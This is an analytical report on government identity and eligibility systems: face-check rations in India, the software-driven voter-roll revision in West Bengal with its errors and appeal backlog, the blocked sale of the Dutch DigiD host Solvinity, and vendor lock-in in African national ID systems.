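Until the end of June 2025, a worker who had known a woman for years could skip the face check and give her the food. The ministry has since told Parliament that centres can still distribute rations without face recognition, but the workers Rizwan interviewed said they no longer had that option. Both may be true if the rules allow exceptions but supervisors penalise workers for making them. In a message Rizwan quotes, one supervisor warned that future ration quantities would depend on how many people had passed the face check. Under that rule, feeding someone the app had rejected would leave less food for others.

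*Karnataka High Court Seeks State's Stand On Anganwadi Workers' Plea* (James, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the court heard that officials were issuing formal notices to workers who did not comply. The workers' union wanted the court to allow physical verification, and its lawyer estimated that poor connectivity made the scheme almost 90% ineffective in rural areas. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 99.94% verification rate that Karnataka reported two months later. A high rate of one-time verification could coexist with serious problems at the monthly check, but hardly with a scheme that has nearly stopped working.

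The ministry has made some concessions. Since 11 February 2026 pregnant women and nursing mothers have been able to register with another document, such as a voter card, if a supervisor approves it. Women can nominate someone else to collect their food, which helps those who can't travel, and the app can match faces offline, which should help with network failures. Neither change lets the worker at the counter use her own judgment to confirm a woman's identity.

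Women who lose their rations also have little chance of getting the decision reversed in time. The ministry runs a free helpline, but the mothers Decode interviewed had not heard of it. The ministry does not separate recipients' complaints from workers' complaints, so it can't say how many recipients have complained about a failed match. The anaemic woman in Bihar gave birth to a healthy baby in December 2025, and her name was still missing from the list when Decode published her story in March 2026.

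In July 2022 the Bombay High Court issued an interim order that grain for Anganwadis in Maharashtra must not stop because of how the Poshan Tracker worked, according to India Environment Portal's *Food supply to Anganwadi Centres should not stopped for not linking Aadhar* (2022). The face match became compulsory three years later. In December 2025 six unions representing 110,000 workers in the state went to the high court again, this time to challenge the face check.

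## Software that flagged voters in West Bengal

In December 2025, software that India's Election Commission was using marked about 13 million voters in West Bengal as doubtful. A mother whose face check fails at an Anganwadi knows right away, because she is standing in front of the phone, but many of these voters learned they had been flagged weeks later, when an official brought a notice summoning them to a hearing. Some say they got no notice and found out only when their names disappeared from the electoral roll.

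The Commission was carrying out a Special Intensive Revision, which requires every voter to return a new form. It started in Bihar in June 2025 and later extended to 12 more states and territories, including West Bengal. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, said the revision removed illegal Bangladeshi immigrants from the voter rolls. The Trinamool Congress, which then governed West Bengal, said the revision took the vote from genuine citizens (Sen, 2026, *West Bengal Assembly Election*). The state was due to vote in April 2026, which left little time to correct mistakes.

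The electoral roll is separate from Aadhaar, but Indians also use the voter card as proof of identity for other services, including the nutrition programme. A 2021 law lets officials ask for an Aadhaar number when someone applies to join the roll, but they may not refuse or delete anyone who cannot supply one, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In June 2026 West Bengal's food department issued an order on re-checking, for the ration list, people who had been deleted from the roll. Lawyers have since told the Supreme Court that some of these people had trouble getting rations. A mistake on the roll can therefore cause the kind of exclusion that fingerprint checks caused in Jharkhand.

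### Linking voters to a list from 2002

West Bengal had last held an intensive revision in 2002. The Commission said that people on the 2002 roll, or with a parent or grandparent on it, could stay registered without showing documents. The chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, said this would move the burden of proof from citizens to the database.

The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, worked out from internal records and interviews how the software did this. The software turned the 2002 paper rolls, most of them in Bengali, into digital text and converted the names into English spelling. It then compared them with the new forms, which booth officers, each responsible for one polling station, had typed into the database. About 3 million people had no match, and the Commission called them "unmapped".

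In December the Commission also used the software on voters who did have a match. It marked a "logical discrepancy" if more than six voters had linked themselves to one ancestor, if a parent was less than 15 or more than about 45 years older than the voter, or if a grandparent was less than 40 years older. It also marked one if the relative's name differed from the 2002 entry or the voter's gender did not fit the name.

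Each rule can catch a false link. If 200 strangers claim the same man as their father, somebody is probably cheating. But the rules also flag ordinary families. If grandchildren count as well as children, as the Reporters' Collective's description implies, a man with three children and four grandchildren on the roll has enough descendants to be flagged.

Spelling caused even more trouble. Members of the Oraon community write the surname Xalxo, but the software converted the Bengali spelling to "Khalkho" and flagged a mismatch. It also flagged mismatches between Md and Mohammed, Sk and Sheikh, and Chattopadhyay and Chatterjee. *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters* (Upadhaya, 2026) describes a retired official whose name was merged with his father's because the software misread "pita", the Bengali word for father. The economist Amartya Sen received a notice because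 his mother appeared to be less than 15 years older than he was. The Wire reported that the software had apparently misread a Bengali 4 as an 8.

A senior official told the Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the digitised rolls, so "we don't know if the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60% accurate". The Commission had reason to be careful, because during the Bihar revision it had told the Supreme Court that its software for finding duplicate voters gave variable results and that many of the suspected duplicates were not duplicates.

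### Whether it was AI

Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister, complained in January 2026 that AI tools had introduced errors into the 2002 rolls, according to The Tribune. Booth officers told Upadhaya that an "AI system" had flagged people, and The Straits Times (2026) also called the software AI.

The discrepancy tests that journalists have published are fixed rules, so they are not AI in the sense used here. The steps before them may well have involved AI, since software that reads scanned print or converts names between alphabets often uses learned models. The Commission has not published which tools it used, or whether two names had to be identical to match or only similar enough to pass a threshold.

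Most likely, learned models misread some names and ages, and fixed rules then treated the errors as grounds for suspicion. Anyone with access to the program could add a rule that treats Md and Mohammed as the same name, but finding the misread entries would require comparing sample pages with the paper originals, separately for each kind of name.

### From 13 million flags to 2.7 million deletions

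Published counts of flagged voters range from 9 million to over 16 million, partly because some count flags rather than people. News On AIR's *Massive Irregularities Found in 2002 West Bengal Voter List During SIR* (2025) lists the figures that the state's chief electoral officer released in mid-December for seven kinds of discrepancy. They add up to 16.7 million, but one voter could have several discrepancies. The internal list that the Reporters' Collective obtained had about 13.1 million people on it, and National Herald's *Bengal SIR* puts the number of people at 13.6 million.

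The Commission then reduced the list to 9.15 million without publishing an explanation. In National Herald's breakdown, mismatched names fell from 8.5 million to 5.1 million, so officials had probably cleared many spelling differences. Two categories, gender and people over 45 registering for the first time, no longer appeared. The number flagged for having too many relatives hardly changed, at about 2.4 million.

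Some voters dropped from the list may still have faced hearings. By 24 January officials had prepared more than 15 million notices, according to internal data that The Reporters' Collective reviewed, but the 9.15 million people still flagged and the 3 million unmapped voters total only about 12 million.

| Stage | People (millions) |
|---|---|
| On the roll before the revision | 76.6 |
| Removed by 28 February 2026, mostly as absent, moved, dead or duplicate | 6.4 |
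| Flagged for a logical discrepancy, mid-December 2025 | 13.1 to 13.6 |
| Still flagged after the Commission's scrutiny | 9.1 |
| Undecided when the final roll appeared on 28 February | 6.0 |
| Kept on the roll by judicial officers | 3.3 |
| Found ineligible by judicial officers and deleted | 2.7 |

*Voters in the dark as 90.82 lakh names deleted from West Bengal* (The Week, 2026) reports the results of the last stage. The revision deleted 9 million voters, as newspapers often report, but that figure overstates the role of the discrepancy rules. About 6.4 million of those names were removed in more ordinary ways, such as a booth officer finding that the voter had died. People removed in that way could apply to register again with a standard form, while the 2.7 million whom judicial officers rejected had to appeal to a tribunal.

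The software flagged even more people in other states, including 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, 41% of the state's voters. Rules that flag two in five voters are of little use for finding fraud, and the Reporters' Collective found that officials across the states had given up checking everyone on the original lists. West Bengal was the only state where undecided cases went to judicial officers.

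### Who came under suspicion

Sen reports that 65% of the 2.7 million were Muslims, who make up about 27% of the state's population. By those figures, a Muslim was about five times as likely as a non-Muslim to be among them.

Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, analysed individual records for 1.28 million voters in six constituencies. The Commission had published the rolls in a form that computers could not search, so Alt News digitised 1,568 files and inferred each voter's religion from their name. It found that 42.2% of Muslim voters and 3.5% of Hindu voters had been left undecided on the final roll, a ratio of 12 to 1. Errors in inferring religion from names are unlikely to produce so large a gap. The choice of constituencies is a bigger limitation, because four of the six are in Malda and Murshidabad, two districts with large Muslim populations and unusually many flags. The ratio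 therefore does not apply to the whole state. In the two Kolkata constituencies it was about 3 to 1.

A comparison with ordinary deletions in the same place is more revealing, because officials used a different test for those. In Bhabanipur, a Kolkata seat where Muslims are 20% of the population, they were 22% of the people removed as absent, moved or dead, but almost 52% of those with a logical discrepancy, a researcher at the Sabar Institute, a Kolkata think tank, told The Week.

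Estimates for single constituencies deserve some caution. In Mothabari, Alt News counted 97% of the undecided voters as Muslim, but The Wire estimated that Muslims were only 69% of the more than 37,000 people judicial officers then deleted. Both can't be right, since The Wire's estimate implies that more than 11,000 non-Muslims were deleted, and Alt News found only about 2,000 among the undecided. The Wire also found that the deletions harmed other groups besides Muslims. In Habra, which is mostly Hindu, deletions were heaviest in areas settled by Hindu refugees from Bangladesh, whose families often lack old papers.

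The rules could have produced much of the difference without anyone intending it. Across districts, The Wire found a correlation of 0.80 between the Muslim share of the population and the share of voters flagged for having too many relatives. It also found a correlation of 0.64 between the share of people from tribal communities and flags for parents who were too young, and it linked this to early marriage. District-level correlations don't prove which individuals the rules flagged, but they are consistent with the rules' criteria. Names such as Sheikh and Mohammed also have several common spellings.

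Sabir Ahamed, founder of the Sabar Institute, told Alt News he believes somebody instructed the software to mark Muslim names. He offered no evidence beyond the size of the gap. Still, spelling and family size do not obviously explain the gap in Manikchak, where Hindus and Muslims are equally numerous and 97% of the voters whose cases were undecided were Muslim. Officers also decided which cases to clear at hearings, so some of the gap may have arisen after the software flagged voters. To separate these causes, an outsider would need the program and a list of which rule flagged each voter, and the Commission has published neither for West Bengal.

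### The Commission's defence

The Commission argued that some of the links were impossible. In an affidavit to the Supreme Court in January, it described two voters with more than 200 supposed children each and seven with more than 100, according to a press report in the library of the Kerala Law Academy (2026). The Commission was right to investigate these cases.

The extreme cases do not justify a limit of six. Commission data reported by The Wire show that 8,682 people had more than ten voters linked to them, and only 50 had more than 20. A limit of ten would have caught every extreme case and flagged between 95,000 and 180,000 voters, compared with 2.4 million at six.

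The Commission also told the court that nothing was automatic, because registration officers signed each notice "after application of mind". Later its lawyer argued that the notices were justified because judicial officers had rejected 47% of the cases before them. Both arguments depend on how carefully people checked the software's results.

### Signing thousands of notices a day

A registration officer is responsible for a whole constituency's roll and has the legal power to decide who is on it. Two officers told the Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. One person signing 4,000 notices in eight hours would have about seven seconds for each. Four people sharing the work would have under half a minute per notice, which is not enough to open a voter's file and compare two spellings.

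According to a senior official in the state's election office, in practice the officer opened the Commission's application, saw how many notices it had generated for an area and gave the command to print them. The official said that whether this counted as applying one's mind was "a question of degree, I suppose".

Booth officers could have corrected many of the errors, because they knew the families. One said that half the people summoned from his area need not have come if he had been allowed to choose. Another had sent a notice to everyone with a discrepancy, even of one syllable, and said, "I will not risk it." An officer who dismissed a flag might have to answer for letting in an illegal voter, while one who passed it on was following the system. Passing flags on was safer still because the Commission had not given officers written instructions on what evidence would settle a case. AI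 laws often require human oversight of this kind, but it gives little protection if the reviewers have no time and can get into trouble for only one of the two possible mistakes.

The Supreme Court then brought in judicial officers as reviewers because the state government and the Commission did not trust each other. The officers had legal training and no stake in the software, but they had to decide nearly 6 million cases before the election. *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports that Justice Joymalya Bagchi told the Commission's lawyer that 70% accuracy would be excellent for someone going through 1,000 documents a day. At 70% accuracy, the officers would have made about 1.8 million mistakes.

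The judicial officers rejected 92.5% of the cases in Nakashipara and 66% in Habra, compared with 45% statewide. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between voters, but The Wire suspects that officers applied different standards. When a lawyer complained that the officers had not recorded their reasons, Chief Justice Surya Kant replied, "We cannot doubt the judicial officers."

Md Nehal Uddin Anwer, an accountant in Kolkata, received a notice that his father's name did not match the 2002 roll, and he was given a hearing to respond. He produced his father's entry from that roll, with its serial number, but officials still deleted him, according to The Wire. Md Shamim Akhtar, a retired air force officer with a passport and his own entry on the 2002 roll, also lost his vote, and said he had never been called to a hearing.

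### The April election

The Supreme Court had set up 19 appeal tribunals, headed by former chief justices and judges. The Commission froze the roll on 9 April, and the tribunals began hearing cases on 13 April, ten days before the first of two rounds of voting. By then people had filed over 3.4 million appeals.

On the same day a group of voters asked the court to extend the freezing date so that they could vote if their appeals succeeded. ThePrint's *Bengal SIR* (2026) reports that the judges would not let people with pending cases vote, and that Chief Justice Kant said they could not put that burden on the tribunals. Bagchi criticised the Commission, saying that it had not used a discrepancy list in Bihar, where it had told the court that people on the old roll need not produce any documents, and that voters were now "sandwiched between two Constitutional authorities". The court later allowed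 anyone whose appeal succeeded before 21 April to vote in the first round, which gave the tribunals eight days. At the pace they kept until August, they would have decided fewer than 6,000 cases in that time.

The court reasonably worried that a vote cast by someone later found ineligible can't be taken out of the ballot box. But a genuine voter's lost vote can't be returned either, and by Bagchi's own estimate there could have been a great many of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the two errors affect different people, since a wrong inclusion creates an opportunity for fraud and a wrong exclusion takes away someone's vote. I think the court could at least have kept people on the roll if their cases had never been heard. Its decision meant that voters bore all the harm from a delay they had not caused.

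Bagchi suggested that the court would have to consider the effect on the result if the number of excluded voters exceeded the winning margin. The BJP won 207 of the 294 seats. In 102 of those, the revision had deleted more names than the winning margin, according to The Caravan's *Control All, Delete*. This doesn't show that the deletions changed the outcome, because many of the deleted people had died or moved and nobody knows how the others would have voted. In May the Supreme Court upheld the Bihar revision as valid and proportionate (Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise*).

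### How long the appeals would take

In August the state's chief electoral officer gave figures on the appeals in response to a request from Isha Khan Choudhury, a Congress member of Parliament, under India's freedom of information law. The tribunals had received 3,810,620 appeals and decided 82,782 of them by 7 August, or 2.17%. Of those decided, 75,443 (about 91%) succeeded and ended with the voter on the roll, while 7,339 ended with the voter off it.

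The tribunals had then been working for 116 days, averaging about 714 decisions a day. At that pace, the remaining 3,727,838 appeals would take about 5,200 more days, or just over 14 years, during which West Bengal would hold at least two more assembly elections.

The pace does not seem to have improved. In September the Commission told the Supreme Court that the tribunals had decided 102,231 appeals, according to The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026). If that count ran to the middle of the month, the tribunals had slowed to about 470 appeals a day, and at that rate the backlog would take over 21 years to clear. In late November, lawyers still put the total at little more than 100,000.

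### Why 91% may be wrong for the rest

If 91% of the 2.73 million people whom judicial officers rejected were genuine voters, the officers wrongly removed about 2.5 million. The decided cases are a poor basis for that estimate, partly because they are not a random sample. The tribunals may have started with simple files, or with people who could pay a lawyer. The Wire acknowledges this but sees no obvious reason to expect a smaller share of genuine voters among the rest. But if strong cases did come first, the success rate should fall as the tribunals reach the weaker ones.

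The 91% also comes mostly from the districts that worked fastest. Murshidabad and Malda, where the software had flagged the most people, account for a third of all appeals, but their tribunals had decided only 1,958 of 1,278,454, so the figure is very weak evidence about those two districts. Results also varied by district. In Birbhum, 173 appeals ended with the voter on the roll and 1,091 with the voter off it, while in North 24 Parganas all 277 decisions were in the voter's favor.

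The figures also combine two kinds of appeal. Some came from deleted voters, and others from people or officials who wanted somebody else removed. A voter who defeated such a challenge would appear as a success despite never having been removed from the roll. For months nobody outside the Commission knew the proportions, and the September affidavit gave no breakdown. In August a lawyer told the Supreme Court that 80% of the appeals were challenges to voters still on the roll, according to Jain's *West Bengal SIR* (2026). In November Gopal Sankaranarayanan, a lawyer for the voters, put the split at about 2.2 million appeals from deleted voters and 1.6 million challenges (42%), according to Webindia123's *WB SIR* (2026).

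The true error rate could therefore be well below 91%, but it would have to be very low for the deletions to look sound. Even if only 45% of the 2.73 million were genuine voters, more than 1.2 million people would have wrongly lost their vote.

### A remedy after the vote

On 11 August the Supreme Court said it could not set the tribunals a deadline. Two weeks later it said they should finish before the 2029 national election. On 23 November, Roy reports, it told the tribunals to hear deleted voters first, postponed the challenges to people still on the roll, and ordered the Commission to add tribunals. To decide 2.2 million appeals by the spring of 2029, the tribunals would need to handle about 2,600 a day, three to four times their average up to August.

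Postponing the other appeals was the most useful part of the order, because it removed 1.6 million cases in which nobody had lost a vote. The court could have done this in April, when it might have helped more people before the election.

Many people struggle even to start an appeal. Firoza Bibi, a domestic worker near Kolkata who cannot read or write, had voted since the late 1980s. Her voter card spells her name Firoja, while her other documents spell it with a z. Somebody else wrote her appeal, which cited a Supreme Court judgment, and uploaded it to a website she does not know how to use. While she waits, she has put off applying for a state payment of 3,000 rupees a month for women.

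Kolkata's municipal election is next. The voters' lawyers say the revision excluded more than 200,000 people in the city, and the court has told the tribunals to give their appeals priority. The Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR* reports that one of the lawyers, Prashant Bhushan, also asked the judges to consider letting people with pending appeals vote in the election. The directions reported after the hearing dealt only with how, where and in what order the tribunals should hear cases.

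## The blocked sale of the company that hosts the Dutch login system

The Dutch login system, DigiD, was working normally in November 2025 when a national dispute began over a US firm's agreement to buy the company that runs its servers. The government found that it could not do the company's work itself or hand it to another company in time, so it banned the sale. More than a year after the deal was announced, the same company still runs the servers.

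Gore-Langton (2026) writes in *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity* that people use DigiD to file tax returns and to reach health insurers, pension funds and local councils. Many of these bodies have no other easy way to verify people's identity online.

### Who runs what

Logius, an agency of the interior ministry, is responsible for DigiD. Van Marum (2025), then the state secretary for digital government, told parliament that the state owns the software and the data, and that Logius's staff, sometimes with hired help, look after the application. DigiD runs on a platform called PICARD. Logius has outsourced the management of PICARD's servers, storage and networks to Solvinity, a company in Amsterdam. The same platform carries MijnOverheid, a portal where citizens receive official letters. Solvinity also works for the justice ministry and several others.

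If Solvinity stopped work tomorrow, the Dutch state would still have the DigiD software, which it owns, but nobody would be keeping the machines running. The state therefore depends on Solvinity to operate the system, whereas some African identity systems depend on their vendors because the software is closed.

The Netherlands had lost a supplier before. After the certificate company DigiNotar was hacked in 2011, the government took over running its systems and moved government websites to other certificate companies. The switch was possible because several other companies already issued the same kind of certificate, whereas nobody else was running a second PICARD.

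### From the offer to the ban

Vitruvian Partners, a British private equity firm, has been Solvinity's majority owner since 2014. Solvinity's lawyers told a court that the shareholders decided to sell in 2024 and asked the Dutch state first, in early 2025, whether it wanted the company, according to Hart van Nederland's *Overheid kreeg kans om DigiD-beheerder te kopen, maar zag daarvan af* (2026). The lawyers said the state declined, no Dutch company made a bid, and the sellers settled on Kyndryl, an IT services company that IBM had spun off.

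The ministry gives a different account, which mentions no offer to the state. According to Van Marum (2025), in *Beantwoording Kamervragen lid Kathmann over de overname van cloudbedrijf Solvinity*, Solvinity told the director of Logius under embargo in March 2025 that its owner was looking for a buyer. In May the director got permission to tell a few people at the ministry, which learned the buyer's name only from the public announcement in November. The sellers may have meant the March conversation as an invitation, or they may have approached somebody else. Either way, the director of Logius, which depended on Solvinity, knew about eight months before the announcement that the company would probably be sold.

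The deal was worth about €100 million and needed clearance from two bodies. One was the competition authority, ACM, which received its notification on 21 November. The other was the Investment Screening Bureau (BTI), part of the economics ministry, which examines whether a purchase threatens security or the public interest. According to the law firm Houthoff's *Kyndryl/Solvinity* (2026), the companies did not at first intend to notify the BTI. The telecommunications law covers purchases that give the buyer relevant influence in the sector, and they argued that Kyndryl already had such influence through its work for the defence ministry. They notified the BTI only after it had answered a request for consultation. The BTI made the notification public on 23 January 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this is very unusual, since the BTI normally works in secret.

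By then nearly every party in parliament wanted the cabinet to stop the sale. The cabinet replied on 10 February that it would wait for the two regulators. In the same letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), the cabinet reported its lawyer's finding that certain American laws would apply to Solvinity if Kyndryl owned it. On 26 February ACM cleared the deal. The two companies together had about 15% of the market, and government buyers could still choose other Dutch and European suppliers. ACM accepted that customers were worried about digital autonomy but found that these worries did not stem from a loss of competition, and it passed its findings to the BTI.

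Parliament also passed a motion asking the government not to renew Solvinity's contract in 2028 if the company was American-owned by then. Only the party JA21 voted against it, according to Techzine's *Kyndryl acquisition likely to cost Solvinity key Dutch contract*.

The contract was due to end on 6 August 2026, and on 27 March Van Marum's successor agreed to extend it by two years. Van der Burg (2026) told parliament that his ministry had considered switching suppliers quickly or running the platform itself, but that neither was possible. Logius did not have enough knowledge or staff to run it, and a new supplier would need 6 to 12 months to learn the platform after a tender. Three citizens asked a court in The Hague to stop the extension. Techzine's *Court rules Solvinity can keep maintaining Dutch digital identity platform* reported that the judge refused on 6 May because essential services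 would otherwise have failed in August.

On 25 May Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, banned the sale on the BTI's advice. This was the bureau's first final ban since its creation in 2020, according to Prompers and Coleman of the law firm Linklaters. Solvinity and Host Lux, which represents Vitruvian, asked Aerdts to reconsider and asked a Rotterdam court to suspend the ban in the meantime so they could complete the sale.

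The court refused to suspend the ban on 14 July. It found no urgency, because the sellers could wait for Aerdts's decision without irreversible harm. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition on public interest concerns*, it also held that she had the power to ban the sale and could reasonably see a threat to the public interest, but told her to examine whether a milder measure would be enough.

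In late August Kyndryl said it no longer wanted to buy Solvinity. Aerdts upheld the ban in October after additional research, according to Telecompaper's *Dutch govt upholds veto on Solvinity sale to Kyndryl after owner's appeal*. On 3 December Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026) reported that the owner had gone to court again. The case still matters to the sellers because they could claim damages from the state if the ban turns out to have been unlawful, as Flib's *Government ban on Kyndryl's takeover of Solvinity* explains. They may also pursue a claim against Kyndryl.

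### American access to the data

The first fear was that the American government could demand the data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, lets US authorities order American companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored in Europe. The Dutch government also cited the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and a presidential order on intelligence gathering. Van Marum said these laws made access possible "in theory".

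Solvinity could hand over only the data it can access. According to Taylor Wessing, Solvinity and the state both say that the company has "in principle" no access to the database with the personal details needed to open an account, such as the citizen service number. It does receive account holders' email and IP addresses. An intelligence service would probably find a list of these for a whole population useful, even though it reveals little about any one person.

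The words "in principle" matter because a company that administers servers can often get at whatever the software on them is processing, even if its contract forbids it. After a security scan in late 2025, Logius prioritised four measures. Three were extra encryption of personal data, in databases, in logs and before storage on the supplier's equipment, and the fourth was backups at another government data centre. By June DigiD had all of them except the extra database encryption, which Logius was preparing, according to the letter of 4 June in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). This suggests that rules and access rights, more than encryption, kept Solvinity away from the account database.

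MijnOverheid is arguably more sensitive than DigiD, since it holds the letters themselves. Logius had agreed in June to carry out the measures there but had not yet set dates. It decided that the measures were not worthwhile for its other services for now. The ban also concerned many other public bodies, because Solvinity handles sensitive data for them.

The government arguably overstated this risk. Van Marum himself cited research by the national cyber security centre that found a low chance of the US government obtaining European citizens' data under the CLOUD Act. Several ministries already used Microsoft's cloud through Solvinity, and he acknowledged that the sale would not change the risk there. The state had therefore accepted the same legal exposure elsewhere.

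The Rotterdam judge suggested encrypting all the data and giving the key to the government or a third party. Houthoff's lawyers think this could keep the data effectively out of American reach, because a company cannot hand over readable data without the key. Their argument holds for stored files and backups, but it is less convincing for a login service, because DigiD has to decrypt an account record on machines that Solvinity manages each time it checks one. Special hardware can reduce this exposure, but using it would have required further changes to a platform that Logius already found hard to move.

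### Sanctions and the power to stop the service

Nieuws.nl wrote that a sale would let the American government shut DigiD down or demand its data. These are separate powers, and a member of parliament asked the government in written questions (Tweede Kamer, 2026) whether the CLOUD Act mainly concerns access to data and does not by itself allow anyone to switch off infrastructure.

If the United States imposed sanctions on the Netherlands, Taylor Wessing explains, Kyndryl might no longer be free to work there, and DigiD could stop. Government customers told ACM that they also feared the mere threat of this. Sanctions between allies are unlikely, but the US government has shown that it can act abruptly. *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, points to the US order of June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's AI models.

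Solvinity could cause an outage without seeing any data if it stopped maintaining the servers, and encryption would not prevent that. Backups would save the data, but citizens could not log in until a new operator got the platform running, which would take months. A promise from Kyndryl would not help much either, because an American company has to obey American sanctions whatever its Dutch contract says. When Kyndryl tried to reassure parliament, it could promise only to do its best.

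This is the best argument for a ban instead of conditions. Making Kyndryl sell Solvinity's government work to a European company was the one milder measure that would have dealt with both risks. The judge also raised it, according to Flib, but no Dutch company had bid for Solvinity as a whole. The judge's other suggestion, encryption, might have needed Kyndryl's cooperation, as Houthoff noted five days before news of Kyndryl's withdrawal. When Aerdts reconsidered the ban that autumn, no buyer remained to accept conditions.

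### The companies' objections

Solvinity's lawyers told the Rotterdam court that many measures could have met the state's concerns without a ban. Kyndryl stressed that the data would stay in Dutch data centres and that nobody would do the work from the United States. These arrangements would help against some kinds of interference, but the American laws apply to data a company controls, wherever the data is stored.

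Kyndryl leads a consortium that is building two data centres for the defence ministry, and a member of parliament asked why an American company was acceptable there. Aerdts (2026) answered that a contract is fundamentally different from control over a company. The judge took a similar view, because the ministry will own the data centres once they are finished. This distinction suits a builder that leaves when the work is done better than it suits PICARD, where Solvinity is also only a contractor but stays and operates the system every day.

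Solvinity also already had a non-EU owner, the British firm Vitruvian. Nobody screened Vitruvian's purchase in 2014, because the Dutch screening rules for the telecoms sector date from 2020 and the general ones from 2023. The state opposed Kyndryl's purchase partly because it would bring Solvinity under American law, which British ownership does not do. But the state has not publicly explained how it compared the two buyers, so outsiders can't judge whether it treated them consistently.

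The lack of published reasons drew complaints. The American ambassador and the American Chamber of Commerce said that the ban created uncertainty for investors, and Prompers and Coleman mention the long, opaque procedure and the absence of a reasoned public decision. Aerdts refused to publish the BTI's advice because it contained business secrets and information about national security. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Aerdts, 2026) says that members of parliament could read a report on her reasons in confidence during July, but that the report left out both kinds of information.

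Some secrecy was unavoidable, because a detailed account of what attackers could reach on PICARD would help them. But the Rotterdam court found that Aerdts had tried to withhold too much, had given poor reasons for confidentiality and had not fully complied with earlier rulings on disclosure. Although she won the case, the court ordered her to pay the legal costs of the sellers and the third parties.

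In April a privacy adviser at Logius, a government agency, warned in the newspaper de Volkskrant that the sale endangered national security, and proposed a legal way out. The cabinet replied in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken's *Kabinetsreactie op spoedverzoek Commissie Digitale Zaken op bericht Volkskrant d.d. 16 april* (2026) that the warning gave it no reason to step up its efforts and that its lawyers had rejected the proposal. It also objected that somebody seemed to have shared classified information with the press. Less than six weeks later Aerdts banned the sale.

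### Why the ban left the dependence in place

A third risk, the loss of knowledge, does not depend on who owns Solvinity. PICARD is custom-built, and Solvinity has most of the experience of running it. Solvinity began building it in November 2020, and the move to it ran a year late.

Aerdts said that Solvinity's services are not unique and that several companies could supply them. *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Van den Berg (JA21) over digitale soevereiniteit* (Van der Burg, 2026) states that any new operator needs time to learn a custom-made platform. Both are true. Logius can choose among several companies when it holds a tender, but once the winner has spent years on the platform, switching takes so long that Logius has almost no choice until the next tender. ACM's finding that buyers had enough alternatives applied to the time of a tender, when the government was already dependent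 on an established operator.

The state banned the sale because Logius could not move DigiD to another host within three months. Otherwise, it could have let the sale go ahead and then switched hosts. The state's standard terms allow it to end a contract when control of a supplier changes, but the judge in The Hague thought it would probably need Solvinity's cooperation to do so and could not be sure of getting it. Blocking the sale was the strongest remaining option, but it left the state dependent on Solvinity.

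Investment screening is therefore a narrow kind of oversight. It lets the state refuse an owner it distrusts when somebody tries to buy a supplier. It does nothing if the supplier goes bankrupt, loses its engineers or suffers a break-in, and it doesn't help the state see the supplier's work. In this case it also left Solvinity with an owner that has wanted to sell since 2024, and with an important contract that ends in 2028. Aerdts said in June that nothing indicated a danger to DigiD's continuity, and that Solvinity has strict contractual duties to keep it available. But staff at a company in that position have reason to look for other jobs, and those duties don't oblige them to stay.

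ACM's advice to public buyers deals with the dependence more directly. Buyers could ask for less custom work, split contracts among several suppliers, and include exit terms in each contract. They could also buy jointly to gain more bargaining power.

### Moving to another operator

Logius is adding detection rules to the monitoring of Solvinity's platform and moving that monitoring to its own security centre. This may be the most useful change since the dispute began, though it is one of the less noticed. Estonia's officials, by contrast, had seen no logs from their card maker before 2017. If Logius's staff watch the platform every day, they will also learn something about how it works.

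Logius is preparing a new tender for running PICARD under a law meant for defence and security purchases, which lets it exclude bidders from countries whose laws could force them to hand over Dutch data. It will make nothing public until it has chosen a winner. Van der Burg told parliament that the next operator should be under Dutch or European control. It is unclear whether Solvinity would qualify with a British owner.

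Logius's current contract with Solvinity ends on 6 August 2028 at the latest, because the two-year extension was the last one it allows. Logius has to choose the new operator by August 2027 if the handover takes 12 months, or by February 2028 if it takes six. A delay like the one in the move to PICARD would push the handover into 2029, and Logius would then have to negotiate a new agreement with Solvinity from a weak position.

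Logius would eventually prefer to run its services on a government cloud that the state controls. Van der Burg gave no date for this and said that the cloud must first be ready to guarantee continuity and security. Logius has a plan for leaving Solvinity, but it was not written with a takeover in mind. When asked how often the government tests such plans for its critical services, Van der Burg replied that a revised policy would require an annual review of whether each plan is up to date. Estonia's 2015 exercise shows that a plan is of little use if nobody has tried to carry it out.

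He also said that the government has no overview of its critical digital services or their foreign suppliers, and does not want one because gathering the information in one place would be a security risk. The risk is real, but the lack of an overview also causes problems. In December 2025, six weeks after the sale was announced, the interior ministry was still working out which critical processes depended on Solvinity. It is now running a pilot scheme to monitor the government's important suppliers.

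## Proprietary identity systems in Kenya and Nigeria, and the open-source alternative

The Dutch state owned DigiD's software and data but lacked the staff to run the platform. Uganda owned the data in its national identity system, but a private supplier controlled the software. Rosemary Kisembo, the head of Uganda's identity authority, said in Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026) that the authority found it very difficult to change or expand the system when the contract ended. She called the old system "very good" but compared it to a black box that the supplier had to open for every change.

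### How a state becomes locked in

Lock-in builds up over years through decisions that each look sensible. Suppose a country buys a complete identity system from one company. Five years later the register holds 20 million biometric templates, which usually work only with that company's matching software. The country can switch to other software only if the contract gave it the original images in a usable format.

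The rest of the system is closed too. Government engineers can't read the source code, so they need the supplier to fix an error or connect a new service. Nobody else can do the work, so the supplier can charge what it likes. Licences cost extra, and Sierra Leone paid for them every year. Moses Vibbie of its civil registration authority called the cost a major burden on the government. If the fee depends on the number of people on file, it rises with enrolment, as the country comes to depend more on the software.

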